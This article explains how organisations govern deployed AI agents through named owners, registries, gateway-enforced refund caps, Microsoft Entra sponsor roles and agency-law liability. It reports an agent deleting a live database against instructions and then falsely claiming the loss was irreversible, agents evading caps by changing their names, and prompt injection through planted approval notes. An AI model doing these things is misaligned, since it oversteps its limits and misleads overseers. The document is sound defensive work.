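# Governing Deployed AI Agents with Named Owners, Spending and Action Caps, and Automatic Controls

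## How a deployed agent acts, and why written instructions do not limit it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling software tools, with some freedom over which calls to make. A chatbot that explains a shop's returns policy only produces text. If the shop connects the same model to its order records and payment system, the model becomes an agent that can look up an order, decide whether the customer qualifies for a refund, and issue it.

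Companies already use agents this way. The Tribune's *Air India Accelerates Customer Service Transformation with Salesforce Agentforce*, a Salesforce press release from September 2026, describes agents that process the airline's refunds, correct passengers' names and start the reissue of tickets. Internal refund processing fell from about 14 days to about 4 hours, and the time for a name change fell from about three days to 30 minutes. The companies reported these figures themselves and gave no error rate. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a similar service to other firms. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, its agents verify the order, confirm that the wrong item arrived and issue the refund. They refer the case to a person only when the sum exceeds the company's pre-approved limit or the case needs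 human judgment.

Customers use agents too. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* describes a San Francisco business founder who uses an agent for her online returns and got $250 back. A shop's refund agent may therefore deal with another agent.

Once software can pay out money, a company needs to establish who answers for it, how far it can go, and how quickly it stops when faulty. A named owner is the identified person in the deploying organisation who answers for the agent and has the power to restrict or stop it. Hard caps are limits enforced by software outside the model, so they hold whatever the model outputs. An action cap restricts what the agent may do, and a spending cap restricts the money. How quickly a faulty agent stops depends on machine-speed controls, which detect or block an action without waiting for a person.

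Most firms have long managed their staff in a similar way. A new clerk gets a manager, a signing limit and a login that opens only some records. The consultancy Bain advises companies to treat each agent like an employee, with its own credentials and a job description that sets goals and limits. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an executive at the software vendor Basware points out that business systems such as SAP already define what a person in a given role can do. An agent that processes invoices may need to read a supplier's record, but that is no reason to let it change the supplier's bank details.

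The comparison with staff is weakest on speed. A clerk who misunderstands the refund policy makes a handful of bad refunds before a colleague notices. In the talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Malhotra (2026), an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, also likens these controls to onboarding new staff, but notes that an agent works continuously at software speed. Malhotra had watched an agent delete about 200 computing workloads in 90 seconds.

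The example from here on is an invented online shop. Its agent handles 100 refunds an hour, or one every 36 seconds, averaging $40 each. That comes to $4,000 an hour, or $96,000 over a full day. The agent has three tools: it can look up an order, issue a refund, or pass the conversation to a person.

### One refund request, step by step

The model at the centre of the agent has no direct connection to the shop's bank. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself. It produces a structured request, known as a tool call, and other software carries out the operation and returns the result to the model. The tool call contains the name of a tool and its inputs, such as "refund order 12346, amount 75".

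The shop has placed a gateway, a program that can allow or refuse each tool call, between the agent and its tools. Suppose its rule is that the agent may refund up to $100 and must hand larger refunds to a person. A customer writes that the jacket in order 12346 arrived torn.

1. The shop's software sends the model the customer's message, the shop's written instructions and a description of each tool. The description covers what the tool does and what inputs it takes. The model never receives the code behind it.
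2. The model responds with a tool call to look up order 12346.
3. The gateway checks the call and lets it through. The order system returns the details: one jacket, $75, delivered six days ago.
4. The shop's software adds those details to the conversation and sends the whole of it to the model again.
5. The model responds with a second tool call, to refund $75 on order 12346.
6. The gateway compares 75 with 100 and passes the call. The payment tool sends the money and returns a confirmation.
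7. With the confirmation in front of it, the model writes to the customer. This response contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

An agent takes more turns to complete a longer task. At each turn, the model chooses the next step based on what the last tool returned, which distinguishes an agent from a fixed script. Because of this, nobody can list in advance every sequence of calls the agent will make.

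Suppose that at step 5 the model had entered $750, because it misplaced a digit or because the customer persuaded it to pay compensation for a ruined holiday. The gateway compares $750 with the $100 limit and rejects the call, so no money moves. The model receives the rejection as the result of its call and can then pass the case to a person or try something else.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* uses an online retailer's service agent to argue that the natural place for a limit is between the model's request and the tool's action, since every action that affects the shop must pass through that point. Without controls, the agent could refund more than it is authorized to, discount products that the retailer meant to exclude, or look up one customer's data while serving another. The commercial gateway described in the piece blocks every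 call by default, and administrators then allow the calls they want. If the rules would always refuse a certain tool, the gateway leaves it off the list it gives the agent, so nothing prompts the model to request it.

The gateway works only if the agent cannot bypass it. In the arrangement Malhotra describes, the gateway holds the real credentials and the agent does not. If the shop gave its agent the password to the payment system, the agent could reach the money without going through the gateway. Anthropic also runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers, and the customer's software usually sees the result only afterwards. Although a web search cannot issue refunds, it can give the agent text written by strangers.

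### What an instruction in the prompt can do

An instruction in the prompt is the easiest control to add to the shop's agent, but it cannot enforce a limit, because the model has to interpret it and weigh it against everything else in the conversation. The prompt is the text the model receives before and along with each request. It could include the sentence "Never refund more than $100 without passing the case to a person." Nearly every deployed agent has instructions like this, and they prevent much of the behavior they prohibit.

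The model sometimes misapplies its instructions. AWS warns in its gateway documentation that agents may misinterpret business rules or act outside their intended authority, with no attacker involved. For example, it may be unclear whether a $90 refund plus a $30 credit for postage exceeds the $100 limit. A person might ask a manager, but the model will choose one interpretation and may choose a different one the next day.

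Attackers can use a more direct method called prompt injection, in which they plant text that the model treats as an instruction. The shop's rules, the customer's complaint and the notes on the order all reach the model as one stream of text, and AWS engineers write that language models do not reliably tell commands from data. A customer could type into the returns form that the manager has already approved $2,000 for this order. A well-trained model will usually ignore this, but the engineers conclude that security design should still treat the model as an untrusted actor, and that the model cannot be responsible for enforcing its own constraints.

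Persistence alone may be enough to get an agent around a written policy. In *Your Customers Just Got an AI Agent*, Birnbaum (2026) argues that customers' personal agents press for refunds and credits longer than people do, and find ambiguities in a policy's wording. This is an opinion column and offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible because an agent loses nothing when an argument fails. It can try another phrasing, and thousands of agents can try at once.

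Malhotra reports that in Anthropic's engineering practice, one sentence in a text file of guidance works about 80 percent of the time. This is an informal estimate from a talk, with no count of trials behind it. The guidance was also mild, such as telling an agent to check whether several failures share a cause before opening a separate investigation into each. A flat prohibition might work much more often, and results might be better or worse with a different model.

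Taken at face value, 80 percent would be far too low for a spending limit. Suppose the shop gets five requests an hour that call for more than $100. On average, the agent would wrongly pay one of them itself each hour, or 24 a day. The chance of getting through an hour without a breach would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent.

Much better compliance helps less than one might expect. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* reports a calculation by AWS chief executive Matt Garman that an error rate of 0.1 percent, repeated over 1,000 loops, leaves about a 35 percent chance of success. (If the errors are independent, the figure is nearer 37 percent.) This calculation applies to a long task in which one wrong step ruins the result. With refunds, one error does not spoil the others. The shop's agent handles 1,000 refunds in ten hours, and at that error rate about one would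 be bad. Most shops could accept that if the bad refund cost $40. But if only a sentence in the prompt limits the amount, it could cost $4,000, so the size of the rare error matters more to the shop than the rate.

Bain recounts a widely reported case from 2025 in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, against repeated instructions. The agent then falsely told the developer that nobody could reverse the deletion. Repeating the instructions did not prevent the deletion, and the agent's own account of the damage was unreliable.

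### What a limit in software can do

Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports that Bice, a speaker for AWS, used chess to explain the distinction. The game determines how the pieces move, without a prompt asking them to move correctly. The $100 limit at the gateway works the same way. In VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore*, an AWS representative uses the same figure for a customer service agent and explains that the company put the rule outside the agent because attackers can subvert the agent's reasoning.

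The enforcing software has the advantage of being much simpler than the model. As Malhotra describes it, the program counts, compares, and allows or denies, without needing to interpret the agent's explanation. A customer can argue with the model, but arguing doesn't change how two numbers compare, and the same request in the same circumstances gets the same answer each time. AWS gives similarly simple example rules, which permit a refund if the amount is under $500 and forbid it if the order is more than 90 days old.

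The shop had other ways to set the limit. Programmers could write a check into each tool, which is more reliable than a prompt, but the AWS engineers note that such checks end up scattered across many programs, where they are hard to audit. The shop could also fix the whole sequence of steps in advance and use the model only for conversation, but that would remove most of the reason for having an agent.

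Written instructions are still useful. A gateway can block a $750 refund, but the model needs instructions to explain why the shop cares and what to offer the customer instead. Without that guidance, the agent will keep attempting actions that the gateway blocks. Malhotra recommends using text to shape what the agent tries to do and infrastructure to limit how badly it can go wrong. Somebody also has to prune the text, because guidance accumulates over time.

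A limit in software also covers only what it measures. The gateway cannot check whether the jacket was really torn, so a false claim for $75 passes as easily as an honest one. A rule applied to each call separately will also miss ten refunds of $75 made in place of one for $750. AWS customers write their gateway rules in Cedar, which was deliberately designed without anything that requires memory between calls, to keep checks fast and predictable, so another component has to keep the running total.

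The rule itself may also be wrong. AWS gives an example in which one rule permits refunds under $100 for a shop's gold-tier customers while another forbids refunds under $500 for the same people. In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission, so those customers cannot get the small refunds the first rule was meant to allow. AWS Greenlight, a service that Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes as available in preview, flags such conflicts before the rules take effect and shows teams which past calls a proposed rule would have blocked. It can also draft rules from a company's procedures and records, but people have to approve them.

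According to Computertrends, such a service's proof covers only the rules and the system that the organisation has modelled. It does not confirm that the organisation chose the right rules. If someone at the shop types 1,000 when the policy limit is 100, the gateway will enforce the wrong limit on every refund until someone with the authority to change it finds out.

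## Assigning each agent a named owner

At the invented shop, the agent's named owner is Helen Brandt, who runs the returns department and is responsible for catching a mistyped refund limit. Before the agent goes live, Brandt approves its purpose and sets the caps that the gateway will enforce. Once it is running, she receives its alarms, suspends it if something looks wrong, and decides when to retire it. She doesn't need to know how to program, but she needs to know what a reasonable refund looks like and what a bad one costs, and she must be able to stop the agent without asking anyone's permission.

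Three other people have jobs that are easy to confuse with hers. Tomas Lind, an engineer, is the technical operator. He manages the agent's settings and credentials, and when Brandt sets the limit at $100, he enters it. The shift supervisor approves individual refunds above that limit. The chief operating officer carries the overall risk of using agents at all and decides how much time Brandt spends on this one each week. If the shop listed Lind as the owner, he could tell whether the agent was working but would have no view on whether a torn jacket deserves a refund. The chief operating officer would have the authority but would probably never open the refund log.

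SiliconANGLE's *Why every AI agent needs an org chart* (2026), a column by an executive at the software vendor AvePoint, divides the work a little differently, among an owner, a reviewer who spot-checks the agent's output on a schedule, an approver, and an escalation lead who can shut the agent down. It says the owner must be one person the company can call at 2 a.m., not a team or a shared inbox. In a small shop, Brandt can also be the reviewer and the escalation lead. A larger company might split these roles, but the owner should still be able to stop the agent, because otherwise she is accountable for something she can't control.

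### The registry entry

The shop keeps a registry that lists each agent with the people and limits assigned to it. The entry for the refund agent might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | refund-agent-01 |
| Purpose | Decide and issue refunds on retail orders. Excludes wholesale orders and compensation for anything other than the goods |
| Named owner | Helen Brandt, head of returns |
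| Deputy owner | Joe Kerr, returns team lead |
| Technical operator | Tomas Lind, platform engineer |
| Approver of single refunds over $100 | Returns supervisor on shift |
| Executive carrying the risk | Anne Walsh, chief operating officer |
| Tools | Look up order; issue refund; pass to a person |
| Caps | $100 per refund; 120 refunds an hour |
| Alarms go to | Brandt, then Kerr after 10 minutes |
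| Who can suspend it | Brandt, Kerr, Lind |
| Access expires | 31 March 2027, unless Brandt renews it |
| Last review | 1 October 2026, by Brandt |
| Status | Active |

The purpose field includes exclusions because "handles refunds" would cover nearly anything a customer might ask for. The caps are in the same entry as the owner's name so that anyone who finds a limit of $1,000 at the gateway can see that Brandt approved $100. The shop should also keep old versions of the entry, because resolving a June dispute over a refund paid in February requires knowing who owned the agent and what its limit was in February.

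A registry has to support lookups by agent and by owner. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) calls for administrators to be able to find who is responsible for a given agent and which agents a given person is responsible for. The shop will need the second lookup when Brandt resigns.

There is little good evidence on how many organisations could fill in such an entry. The SiliconANGLE column cites a survey by the software vendor Gravitee in which 14.4 percent of organisations had full security approval for all their agents, and more than half of deployed agents ran without security oversight or logging. NHI Mgmt Group, a publisher on the security of software accounts, cites the 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey, in which 44 percent of organisations had some policy for managing agents, although 92 percent agreed governing them was critical. Neither publication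 gives a sample size, and a vendor of controls stands to gain from alarming results.

None of these figures measures how many agents have a named owner. The 44 percent suggests a rough upper limit on the share of organisations with formal ownership rules, because an organisation with no policy on agents is unlikely to require an owner for each one. Some managers may still look after agents informally. A company could get a better number from its own records by listing every credential used to make a tool call last month and asking a current employee to claim each one.

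### Sponsors and owners in Microsoft's system

Microsoft has built named owners into Entra, the system many companies use to manage staff accounts and logins. Its Entra Agent ID service gives an AI agent its own account. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, a companion product that lists agents and their owners. Microsoft is extending Entra identities to agents built on platforms from other companies, including Salesforce, Amazon, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and expects to finish in December.

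Microsoft calls the technical operator the "owner", so at the shop Lind would be the agent's owner in Entra. Brandt would be the sponsor, who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether it should continue. An agent with its own user account, for instance because it needs a mailbox, can also have a manager. Microsoft's guide lists the following powers for these roles, with one later change to the sponsor's powers.

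| | Sponsor | Owner | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required when someone creates the agent | Yes | No | No |
| Can disable the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can re-enable it | No | Yes | No |
| Can delete it recoverably | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can delete it permanently | No | Yes | No |
| Can change settings and credentials | No | Yes | No |
| Can request access for it | Yes | Yes | Only for its user account |

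Microsoft's documentation used to say that sponsors could both enable and disable an agent. According to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), an entry in an independent log of changes to that documentation, Microsoft revised the text on September 4. Sponsors can still disable an agent, but if they do so by mistake, they must ask an owner or an administrator to re-enable it. *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), from the same log, explains that disabling an agent blocks users from reaching it and stops Entra from issuing it tokens, the digital passes it presents to other software. This wording covers new tokens, so a company should test how long a disabled agent can keep using one it already holds.

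It makes sense for the shop to require another person for a restart. If Brandt stops the agent for no good reason, some customers wait longer for their money and everyone notices. But if she restarts it before Lind has found the fault, the losses resume, perhaps unnoticed, which is a much bigger problem than the inconvenience of involving another person.

Entra's sponsor is still not a full owner, because a sponsor cannot change the agent's settings. Brandt could request access for the agent and could cut it off, but somebody else would have to lower the refund limit. The shop therefore needs its own rule that Lind changes a cap only on Brandt's recorded decision. The manager has even less power than the sponsor. The manager's name appears beside the agent in the administrators' console, but a manager who discovers a fault cannot stop the agent in Entra.

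Microsoft also allows a group to act as sponsor, which gives every member the sponsor's powers, and an agent can have up to 100 sponsors. A group remains in place if one member resigns, but it also works like the shared inbox that the SiliconANGLE column warns against. The shop could name Brandt individually and add a small group as a backup, as long as the registry still lists one person as accountable.

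### From creation to retirement

Entra requires a sponsor to create an agent identity, but the default sponsor may be the wrong person. When an employee creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor, Entra makes that employee the sponsor, unless they hold one of the administrator roles for agents. If Lind built the refund agent and skipped the field, he would answer for refund policy. According to Simform, a software company, Microsoft documents no setting for changing this default in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, so someone has to correct the name afterwards. NHI Mgmt Group recommends requiring that an owner be assigned before an agent receives any credentials. The shop could go further by requiring Brandt to accept the role before Lind can connect the payment tool.

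If the shop later expands the agent's purpose to include changing delivery addresses, the agent will need a new tool, which requires a new decision by Brandt. Entra handles such requests through access packages, which are bundles of permissions that can have an expiry date. A sponsor can request a package and give a business reason, or the agent can request one itself. Both kinds of request go to approvers chosen by the company. To judge whether the agent's own request makes sense, the approvers need to know its purpose as recorded in the registry.

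An agent's purpose can also drift without any new permission. If the sales team starts sending wholesale customers to the refund agent, the agent will make the same tool calls but apply terms that nobody wrote for wholesale. No identity system will detect this, but Brandt might if she reads a sample of the refunds.

An agent is most likely to become orphaned, meaning that it keeps running with nobody responsible for it, when its owner leaves. When Brandt leaves, the shop closes her account, but the agent has its own credentials and keeps paying out 2,400 refunds a day. Its alarms go to a mailbox that nobody opens. NHI Mgmt Group describes the same sequence, in which no one is clearly in charge of reviewing or revoking the agent's access after its creator leaves. A transfer within the company can be harder to spot than a resignation. If Brandt moves to marketing, her account stays active,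 so a search for agents with departed owners will miss this one.

Microsoft gives two accounts of how Entra prevents this. According to its governance overview, sponsorship passes automatically to the departing sponsor's manager. In its instructions for administrators, an administrator adds the transfer as a task in a workflow for people who move or leave, alongside tasks that email the manager and any co-sponsors. Simform notes the discrepancy and adds that the task works only if the directory records a manager for the person leaving. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* is closer to the overview, stating that agents transfer silently if nobody has set up the workflows. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* (2026) listed automatic transfer among the features reaching general release in June.

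Since the documentation does not settle the matter, an administrator should create a test agent, give it a test sponsor with a manager, and remove the sponsor to see what happens. *Troubleshooting*, an independent support guide, lists failures that such a test might reveal. In one, a sponsor who left three weeks earlier is still on record. In another, the system has the sponsor's leaving date but never started a transfer. The guide also covers the opposite failure, in which the system disables working agents overnight because their sponsor left.

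A successful transfer changes the name in the owner field, but Brandt's manager may not know that the refund agent exists, let alone what its limits are. The shop could give the new owner two weeks to read and confirm the entry, and suspend the agent if they don't. A suspension will annoy customers, so the shop should send reminders well before the deadline.

Expiring access provides a fallback. As the expiry date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses that access. An orphaned agent will therefore eventually lose any permissions it received through access packages with an expiry date. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that permissions assigned directly have no expiry, approval or audit controls.

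Renewal can become a habit, so the shop also needs Brandt to review the agent's actions periodically. She might read 50 refunds chosen at random, check how often the gateway refused a call, and ask whether the $100 limit still suits the shop's prices. In a May Q&A session, staff at Microsoft (2026) wrote that companies still handled such reviews manually. The change log's page on *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which consists of AI-written summaries, has since listed a preview feature that lets administrators require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors, and act against agents that don't meet these requirements.

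The same page describes a preview policy for inactive agents. It notifies the owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90, and deletes it after 455, a year after disabling it. This removes forgotten experiments, but it would never catch a refund agent with no owner, because that agent is active every hour of the day.

Retiring an agent should start with disabling it, since deletion is harder to reverse. Brandt disables the agent, and the shop waits a few weeks to see whether anything depended on it. Lind then removes its credentials from the gateway and deletes its identity. NHI Mgmt Group advises recording who approved the shutdown and which permissions the company revoked. The shop should keep the registry entry and logs after the agent is gone, because customers may dispute its refunds for months.

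In Entra, Lind needs to distinguish between disabling an agent and disabling its blueprint, a template from which a company can create many agents. According to the change log, disabling a blueprint across all the organisations that use it can break related agents elsewhere. If the shop had built its refund and delivery agents from one blueprint, it would need to disable the refund agent's own identity and leave the blueprint enabled.

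### An identity the agent cannot change

The owner's caps and alarms work only if the gateway can identify the agent making each call. Suppose the refund agent writes its own name into its requests, and the gateway allows 120 refunds an hour under each name. The gateway refuses the 121st refund, but if the next request uses the name "refund-agent-02", the gateway starts a new count. With ten names, the agent could issue 1,200 refunds in an hour. At an average of $40 each, that is $48,000, when the cap was meant to limit the agent to $4,800.

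In his talk, Malhotra illustrates this with an agent called "Sachin" that uses up its allowance and returns as "Sachin two". This can happen without any intent to cheat, for example if a badly written program restarts the agent under a new name after every refusal.

The solution is for infrastructure outside the agent to supply the name. In the setup Malhotra describes, every agent session runs beside a gateway that already has the agent's identity and adds it to each request before passing the request on. A request that bypasses the gateway lacks both the identity and the credentials.

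An agent can also start other programs, and these need to carry the same identity. Malhotra's team runs its work on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across many machines. When an agent starts a job, Kubernetes labels the job with the agent's identity, and any jobs that job starts inherit the label. Ownership checks, limits and alarms can then use the label without the gateway having to follow each job.

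Suppose the shop's agent has 600 returns to process after Christmas and divides them among six helper programs. If each helper had its own allowance of 120 refunds an hour, all 600 could go out within the hour. With an inherited stamp, the six share one allowance, and the backlog takes five hours. If that is too slow, Brandt can raise the cap for the week, but she is then responsible for that decision.

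One stamp may still cover several sessions. Malhotra's gateway can attach a separate number to each session so an operator can tell which one is misbehaving. Sharing an identity between different agents is riskier. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, unpublished agents in the same project share one sign-in identity, and each gets its own when its developer publishes it. If a company lets unpublished agents work with real data, it will have trouble telling from the sign-in records which agent did what.

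The log should also record the person for whom the agent acted. Malhotra's deleted workloads show why. The agent's cleanup command had lost its filter, so it matched everything, including work belonging to about 20 engineers. The agent was using Malhotra's own token, so it did nothing he was technically forbidden to do. A system that checked only the token could not distinguish the agent's deletions from his own.

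At the shop, Kerr might ask the agent to clear some old claims. The log should then include both names, because with only Kerr's he would appear to have issued 40 refunds himself in a minute, and with only the agent's nobody could tell the refunds staff requested from those customers requested. A useful entry would read: "refund-agent-01, session 4471, acting for J. Kerr, refund of $75 on order 12346, allowed." It can leave out Brandt's name because the registry shows who owned the agent that day.

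The distinction also affects which rules apply. Entra lets administrators set conditions on when an agent may sign in. According to the change log, these conditions do not apply when the agent acts on a user's behalf, because Entra treats the user as the one signing in. If an administrator blocked the refund agent this way, it might still be able to work under Kerr's name.

### Objections to naming an owner

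A fair objection is that an owner recorded at deployment did not approve any particular action. Brandt signed off on the agent in March, but she had no part in its decision in November to pay $75 for a jacket that was never torn. NHI Mgmt Group observes that conventional access management assumes a clear link between the person, the request and the decision, and that agents break this link because no human decides each step.

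The objection is right about the log, which should never show Brandt as the approver of a refund she did not see. It does less damage to ownership, because what she approved was a range of actions. When she set the limit at $100 she accepted that some refunds below it would be wrong, much as the manager of a busy returns desk does. She answers for whether the range was reasonable, and for what she did when evidence of false claims reached her. If the agent pays $750 because Lind mistyped the limit, the error is mainly Lind's, though Brandt should explain why her reviews missed it. (Whether the shop owes anyone money for the mistake is a separate, legal question.)

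This reply is weaker when nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. An owner who approved sensible limits and reacted promptly has done her job, and a company that still blames her has misunderstood the role.

A more serious worry is that an owner without time or power merely absorbs the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can similarly take the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over what happened, and so protect the system and the organisation behind it.

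The numbers partly support this worry. The shop's agent issues 2,400 refunds a day, and checking each for one minute would take 40 hours. If Brandt owned 60 agents and spent a 40-hour week on nothing else, she would have 40 minutes for each. Microsoft expects companies to have thousands of agents, perhaps millions, which is too many to oversee manually, but it also wants every agent to have a human sponsor. That can work only if sponsors mostly set limits and respond to alarms, and if no sponsor has too many agents.

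NHI Mgmt Group responds that ownership is not real governance if the person on record cannot influence the agent's access or operating rules. By that standard, the crumple zone describes bad ownership, and a company can check whether its owners have that influence. Brandt should be able to refuse a launch, lower a cap and suspend the agent on her own judgment. She also has to receive the alarms, and the chief operating officer has to give her enough time for the work.

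Brandt's formal power to suspend the agent may not be enough. If the shop judges her on how quickly customers get their refunds, every suspension counts against her, and she will hesitate. The shop can check this by having her suspend the agent as a drill on an ordinary morning, then recording how long it takes and whether anyone complains to her about the queue.

Even a capable owner with full authority is slow compared with the agent. If an alarm wakes Brandt at 2 a.m. and she suspends the agent 15 minutes later, it will have issued 25 more refunds, worth $1,000 on average. She could hardly have acted faster, so if the shop gave the agent no automatic stop, the loss should not count against her, and the chief operating officer should explain why there was none.

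## Who answers in law when an agent exceeds its authority

If the shop's agent promises a customer too much, the customer's claim is against the shop. Being named in the registry does not by itself make Helen Brandt personally liable. She might be liable for her own misconduct, such as helping a friend file false claims, and some industries place personal legal duties on senior managers. Otherwise, her role determines what she must do and explain inside the company, and the shop pays any money owed.

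Whether the shop has to pay depends partly on agency law, the rules for when one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal). These rules predate software because employees also promised customers too much.

Actual authority is what the principal has permitted the agent to do, including anything the agent can reasonably infer from its instructions. Apparent authority is what an outsider could reasonably believe the agent may do, based on something the principal said or did. A store that puts a clerk behind the returns desk leads customers to believe the clerk can approve returns. If the manager has privately told the clerk to approve nothing over $100, the clerk has no actual authority for a $300 refund. But the clerk may still have apparent authority, in which case the store must honor the refund. The clerk's own claims of authority are not enough, because the customer's belief must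 be based on what the store said or did.

### A $300 promise under a $100 cap

Suppose Maria Ortiz complains to the shop that the zip on her $300 coat broke within a week. The gateway blocks the agent's request for a $300 refund, but the agent writes to Ortiz that the shop has approved her refund and asks her to post the coat back, instead of passing the case to a person. That message is ordinary text, so it doesn't go through the gateway. No money has moved, but Ortiz has a written promise from the shop's website.

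The agent had no actual authority to make this promise. If a human clerk had written the message, Ortiz would have a good argument for apparent authority. The shop put the clerk in charge of returns, let the clerk announce decisions, and never mentioned a $100 limit to customers. The promised refund also equals what she paid. Her argument would be much weaker if the agent had promised $3,000, or if a notice in the chat window had told her that staff must confirm any refund over $100. It would probably fail if she had known about the limit, or had tricked the agent with a forged note from the manager.

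Whether the shop owes Ortiz a refund depends on more than apparent authority. In common-law countries, courts often won't enforce a bare promise to give someone money, but Ortiz gives something up when she sends back the coat. If the coat was defective, consumer law may entitle her to a refund whatever the agent wrote. The $100 cap only determines who at the shop may approve a refund, so it doesn't change what the shop already owes.

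Another difficulty is that agency law describes relationships between people. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary, defines an agent as a person who consents to act for another person under that person's control. Software cannot consent, and the *Restatement*'s commentary treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. This treatment probably doesn't help the shop, because a court could skip the question of authority and treat the message as the shop's own statement. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 also prevents a company from escaping a contract solely because software made it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the company.

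### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's automated promises is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after the trip.

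Moffatt bought two full-price one-way tickets for about C$1,640 and applied for the discount within a week. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. Customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

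Rivers found negligent misrepresentation and did not rely on apparent authority. To establish negligent misrepresentation, a claimant must prove that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, so the tribunal set damages at the difference between the full and discounted fares, C$650.88. With interest and fees, the airline had to pay C$812.02.

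The need for reliance affects which claim a customer of the shop can make. If the agent tells a customer that she can return a coat after wearing it for two months, and she buys it for that reason, her position is close to Moffatt's. Ortiz already owned her coat when the agent promised her $300, so she cannot say that the promise led her to buy it. Her better argument is that the shop made her a binding promise.

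*Moffatt* has little force as precedent. The law firm AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* describes the tribunal as an online body that resolves certain claims of up to C$5,000. Its decisions do not bind any court. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written evidence alone. Air Canada said that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so a company that shows its terms might do better. The chatbot also only gave information and could not issue a refund.

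In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant's discrimination suit proceed against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. The court accepted that Workday could count as the employers' agent because the employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, but the ruling suggests that a vendor can share legal responsibility with the company that deploys its product, at least under discrimination law.

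### Whether agency law fits software

Legal scholars disagree about how far to take the comparison with a human agent. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong. An agent may know things that its principal doesn't, has discretion over how to reach a goal, and may fail to serve the principal's interests. Kolt borrows an example in which a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform from a $100,000 investment. The instruction leaves open whether some ways of making money are off limits, when the agent must ask for consent, whether it may delegate to other agents, and who is liable if it causes harm.

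A company can offer a clerk a bonus, check the clerk's work, and dismiss the clerk for giving away money. Kolt doubts that these methods will work on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no clerk could match. Kolt concludes that governing agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure, including ways to make their activity visible and to assign liability.

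Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object to applying agency law directly to software, partly in response to the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who had urged society to take the word "agent" seriously in its legal and social sense. They regard AI agents as fundamentally software, and warn that treating them as human representatives helps people who want to argue that software is conscious.

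They would use agency law to specify which harms to avoid and which goals to meet, and leave engineers to work out how. Part of their answer is the API, the defined interface through which one program asks another to do something. Like the shop's gateway, an API can refuse a request, so nobody needs to threaten the agent with punishment. They also find that computer scientists have largely overlooked an agent's duty of loyalty and the problem of conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include both when training agents.

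The main disagreement is over whether current law and engineering are enough. Desai and Riedl think they can cope if training keeps improving, while Kolt wants new institutions. Ortiz's refund gives each side some support. An API keeps the $300 in the shop's account, as Desai and Riedl would expect, but it doesn't stop the agent from promising the money. Someone then has to decide who bears the loss, and the agent has no money of its own. A company may prefer to pay and avoid the argument. Desai and Riedl mention a business founder whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices. He honored the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

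### What official bodies expect

Singapore's guidance is close to the shop's arrangement. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions before deployment, allocate responsibility among the people involved, and decide which actions need human approval.

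The EU AI Act is binding, but its human oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can monitor, override and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, a role much like that of the named owner.

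An ordinary refund agent is not on the Act's high-risk list. The rules for uses on that list were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027. A company that uses agents for hiring or lending should confirm which date applies.

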